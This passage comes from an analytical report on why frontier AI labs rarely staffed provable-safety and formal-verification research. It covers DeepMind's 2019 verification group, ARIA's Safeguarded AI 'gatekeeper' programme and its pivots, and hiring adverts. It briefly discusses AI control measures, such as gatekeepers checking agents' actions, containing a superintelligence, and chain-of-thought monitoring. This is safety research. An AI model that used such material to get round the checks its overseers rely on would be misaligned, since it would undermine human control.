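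This evidence comes from one team. OpenAI gave Superalignment its goal from the start, and Anthropic says it values a few large research efforts, so members of those teams may have had less say in what they worked on. If so, their leaders' opinion of provable safety would have mattered more than the teams' mix of skills.

### Specialists the labs already employed

DeepMind had verification researchers well before most of the hiring this report covers. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the work of DeepMind's seven-member Robust and Verified Deep Learning group. The paper defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. The group searched for inputs that made networks fail, trained networks to meet specifications, and tried to prove that the networks met them.

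One of their examples was a picture of a sloth. If someone changes each pixel by a carefully chosen amount of at most 0.0078, or about 2/255 of its range, a classifier becomes more than 99 per cent confident that it is looking at a race car. To prove that no change of this size can fool a network, let m(x) be the network's score for "race car" minus its score for "sloth" when it sees image x. The specification is

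m(x) < 0 for every allowed version x of the picture.

There are far too many versions to check one by one, so the group calculated a number U that m(x) can never exceed. If U is negative, the property is proved. As with later verifiers, a U that is too loose can leave a true property unproved. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* describes a form of this method that works for many kinds of network and specification, and that can be stopped at any time and still give a valid U.

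The group also calculated such bounds quickly during training to make networks easier to verify. On two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, this gave lower provable error rates than earlier methods. The group hoped to later check properties including consistency with the laws of physics and constraints that rule out catastrophic failures.

Few of these methods required experience with a proof assistant. Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, interviewed Kohli, who led the group and had previously worked on machine learning, game theory, information retrieval and computer vision. He said DeepMind's founders were very supportive of making sure AI was safe to deploy. So one of the three labs staffed a form of provable-safety research before 2020, under someone from mainstream machine learning,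 and a shortage of people trained in traditional formal methods had not stopped it from starting.

It is less clear why the work did not continue into the AGI safety team's later agenda. By June 2019 Kohli was also running DeepMind's science programme, which applied machine learning to problems such as predicting protein shapes. DeepMind does not seem to have said publicly what happened to the verification group or where its other members went.

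Scarcity could still be the explanation, because a group of seven is fragile. If its leader takes on another job, a few members leave, and hardly anyone else has their skills, the work may stop even though the company still values it. But DeepMind had found a leader for the group in machine learning, where it recruited all the time, so it had at least one way to replace people.

The growth of AI models is another possible explanation. Kohli and colleagues warned in 2019 that verification methods did not scale easily to modern networks, which might have hundreds of millions of parameters. A year later OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, almost 1,300 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. Kohli's group also favoured a specification that had no obvious equivalent for a general chatbot: small changes to an image should not alter its label. They recognised that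 correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely and hoped that systems could learn specifications from feedback. A lab whose own researchers had run into these limits might have moved them to other work even if it could easily have hired more.

The labs were also willing to hire mathematicians, but mainly to make models more capable. OpenAI advertised a research scientist post in the mathematical sciences at $380,000 to $460,000 for people with a current or recent academic post in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, and accepted applicants who had yet to learn modern AI. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026), an advert for students and recent graduates, offered $295,000 to top competitors in mathematics and programming contests, who would train for a month and then join a permanent research team. OpenAI did not ask for experience with proof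 assistants in either advert, but Google DeepMind did for its verified-code post. Winning contests does not make someone a proof engineer, and some members of OpenAI's cohort could have joined a safety team. Still, OpenAI was prepared to recruit people for their mathematical ability and teach them AI afterwards, and it could have made logicians the same offer for Superalignment. If capability teams took most of the people with these skills, that was at least partly the company's choice.

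### Safeguarded AI, where the agenda had public money

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme gave provable safety the money and leadership it lacked at the labs. It started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it has £59 million in funding. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks other AI agents' proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and a safety specification. ARIA planned to fund mathematical tools, machine learning to turn frontier models into gatekeepers, and trials in fields such as energy and transport.

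ARIA lists 22 theory projects under *Safeguarded AI*. Universities lead 16 of them, 13 in Britain and the others in Pisa and Tallinn. Independent researchers and small organisations lead the rest. At least nine titles refer to category theory, the abstract mathematics of how structures fit together, or to its tools. Others concern verification, probability or logic. Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford, for example, works on formal certification of AI agents. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) describes a team at Topos Research UK, with a colleague in Florida, that wanted to help experts and computers design an auditable model of the setting where an AI system will operate.

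ARIA does not report any trouble finding theorists, and it may have had more than it could use. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a blog post by a mathematician who was not involved, reports that about 60 people met in Edinburgh in November 2025 to work on the programme. One researcher had to combine all the teams' theories, which the mathematician thought would be an enormous job. Dalrymple had recently changed the plan, separating all but a few teams from the main project and leaving the separated teams free to work on what they liked. The mathematician had spoken to several participants, but fewer than he wanted, and apologised for any errors. If he was right, the problem was combining the teams' work.

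ARIA was more concerned about recruiting machine-learning staff. Its April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to a single non-profit to do the programme's machine-learning work. Applicants had to show that they could attract world-class machine-learning researchers and engineers, and ARIA asked for their recruitment plans. It warned that it might fund nobody. These were the people frontier labs were best at recruiting, so provable-safety projects outside the labs may have struggled most to hire the kind of staff the labs already had.

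The same call invited leading AI companies to set up a separate British non-profit to do the work. A lab that wanted provable-safety research but lacked the mathematicians could have joined a programme that was already paying 22 theory teams. The terms may have put companies off. The non-profit needed its own board, at least £3.6 million from other sources, and the ability to keep its technology away from profit-making owners. ARIA named no bidders when it announced the end of the competition, so it is unclear whether any of the three labs was interested.

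The deadline for full bids was 1 October (ARIA, 2025), but ARIA abandoned the competition shortly before then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that ARIA did so because a dedicated machine-learning team had become much less valuable. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the capabilities he had wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the teams. This could suggest that the likely bidders were weak, which would fit a shortage of suitable people, but he did not give that as his reason.

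In 2026 ARIA changed the plan again, dropping a second round of trials in physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him as director. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons for the changes since 2024: AI had progressed faster than expected, and countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that would let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and other designs. The programme ends in late 2027.

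Ammann's plan starts with cybersecurity partly because formal methods have already worked there. In an earlier US military research programme, testers repeatedly attacked systems built from verified components, including seL4, and the components withstood the attacks, even on a helicopter that could carry a crew. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Proof specialists could contribute most directly to this kind of work because a firewall's specification is much clearer than a chatbot's.

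Some of the plan's remaining research questions need neither proofs nor machine learning, so more proof engineers would not settle them. One is how people with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification, which draws on economics, psychology and the theory of collective choice. Another is how a regulator could trust a company's proof about its own system.

Dalrymple gave a broader account of what had gone wrong in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. In 2022 he had expected the work to take five to ten years, so it would be ready in 2027 at the earliest, but it was already needed to prevent the deployment of a dangerous superintelligence. The work also depended on everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous agreeing to use AI safely. He no longer thought this was politically feasible, because some companies and governments would rather race than slow down together.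 He still thought people could build the technology for narrow uses.

A shortage of specialists could have contributed to the delay, because a larger profession might have had the mathematics ready sooner. But the programme started about two years after Dalrymple first wrote down the plan, and ARIA then found theorists to work on it. Having more theorists would not have persuaded rival governments to cooperate.

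ARIA's experience is an imperfect guide to what a lab could have done. A researcher with an ARIA grant can stay at the same university, keep teaching and publish openly. Moving to a lab means giving up some of that, and many theorists may have objected to helping a company build more powerful AI. Others may not want to work on AI at all. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), a mathematician was glad that ARIA was paying British category theorists to work on safety instead of capabilities, but pointed out that they could equally stay out of AI and study biodiversity or epidemics. Category theorists are also not proof engineers, and some may have no experience of verifying software. The programme shows that specialists would work on provable safety when someone paid them to, but not that they would have joined a lab. A lab could instead have funded them at their universities, as ARIA did.

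### Other reasons the research went unstaffed

The labs may have doubted that provable safety would work. OpenAI's description of superalignment as fundamentally a machine-learning problem suggests such doubt. Even Dalrymple, who supports the approach, wrote in 2023 that formally verifying fully general AI might be impossible, and proposed using such AI to find certified solutions to well-defined tasks instead. Three years later he described how a superintelligence locked in a secure container could do this. Engineers would specify a problem so tightly that it had a single correct answer, perhaps with some 50 criteria for breaking ties, and the AI system would then be unable to hide anything harmful in its solution. He estimated that tasks of this kind generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP, so a company that sells general assistants might see little use for the method.

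Doubts about timing would have had the same effect. Dalrymple said in 2022 that the work would take five to ten years, but one critic, Connor Leahy, thought 30 to 60 years was more realistic. A research leader who believed Leahy and expected very powerful AI within a decade would have assigned people to other work.

The shortage may itself have caused some managers' doubts, since people who have never worked with a verification expert may underestimate what one can do. It doesn't explain the doubts of Leike, who co-led Superalignment and had worked on verification himself. He evidently knew about neural-network verification too, since Kohli and colleagues thanked him for contributing to their 2019 article.

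A lab could also have believed that proofs would work eventually but wanted results it could use on its current models. Shah, for example, preferred research that Google DeepMind could build into its own practice. The biggest change in his team's plans for 2025 was a move towards monitoring models' chains of thought, which a lab can try on an existing model and adjust when it fails. A lab could not apply a proof about a small network to a large one until someone found a way to extend it. It is harder to explain why safety teams did not staff work on verifying the ordinary software around a model, because a lab could have used the results straight away.

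The labs may have thought formal verification was a job for security engineers. Anthropic put its verified-kernel project in its security department, and DeepMind's verified-code work was also outside its safety team. If so, the labs did staff some of the work that a provable-safety agenda would include, and there would be less unstaffed work for a shortage of experts to explain.

Finally, the labs may have chosen their agendas first and written the adverts to match. Managers usually choose a project and then advertise for people who can do it, as DeepMind did when it sought cognitive scientists for debate and proof experts for verified code. If hiring normally works this way, safety adverts left out proof skills because of earlier decisions about research. Their absence does not show why the labs made those decisions. The labs may have doubted formal methods or wanted usable results.

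It also fits with a shortage. A research leader might give a proof project a 10 per cent chance of success, expect nothing usable for five years, and know that finding three good people would take most of a year. Any one of these could be enough reason to choose something else. If so, the shortage contributed to the decision but did not determine it, because the other two reasons would have remained even if specialists had been plentiful. The fourth premise is that the labs would have gone ahead if they could have found the people, which is a stronger claim than that hiring would have been difficult.

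### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Adverts that don't mention proof skills are weak evidence for any of these explanations. Suppose a lab that was interested in these skills but limited by a shortage would leave them out 80 per cent of the time, because it expected nobody to apply, and a lab with no interest would leave them out 98 per cent of the time. One such advert would then multiply the odds of a shortage, relative to a lack of interest, by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Further adverts from the same lab would add less evidence, since they may all result from one decision.

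The most useful evidence would be an event that is likely under one explanation and surprising under the other, such as managers approving a safety project and then dropping it because they couldn't staff it. If this were ten times as likely under a shortage as under a lack of interest, someone who gave the shortage a 20 per cent probability should raise it to about 71 per cent. These figures are made up, but such an event would be much more informative than evidence that fits both explanations equally well.

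| Evidence | If a shortage decided the matter | If the labs did not want the research | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification posts on safety teams | Adverts that stay open for months | No adverts | None among the fifteen adverts |
| Internal proposals | Managers approve some, then drop them for lack of staff | Managers reject them, or nobody makes them | Not public |
| Experts already at a lab | They start projects once they have a few colleagues | They work on something else | DeepMind had a verification group in 2019; Leike worked on other approaches |
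| Outside specialists | Safety teams pay university groups to do the work | Safety teams spend the money elsewhere | ARIA found specialists; the OpenAI Foundation sought a formal-methods director in 2026 |
| AI systems that write proofs | Safety teams take up verification soon afterwards | Safety teams keep much the same agenda | Too early to tell |

The last row is close to a natural experiment. AI systems made proofs much easier to write in 2026, so a lab that had held off on verification projects only because it lacked specialists should start some within a year or two. DeepMind's July 2026 summary covers work from before most of this change, so it can't settle the question. If no such projects have started by 2028, the shortage explanation will be much harder to defend.

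New projects would be harder to interpret, because easier proofs also make the research look more promising, and that alone might persuade a lab that used to think verification would never scale. Simple verification of ordinary software was already feasible with enough proof engineers, so if labs rushed to do that first, it would suggest that labour had been the obstacle. Starting with projects that depend on new ways of verifying large networks would suggest that they had been waiting for better methods.

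Research leads could settle much of this question by describing which proposals they turned down and why. Former members of DeepMind's verification group could also say whether the group ran out of people, support or ideas.
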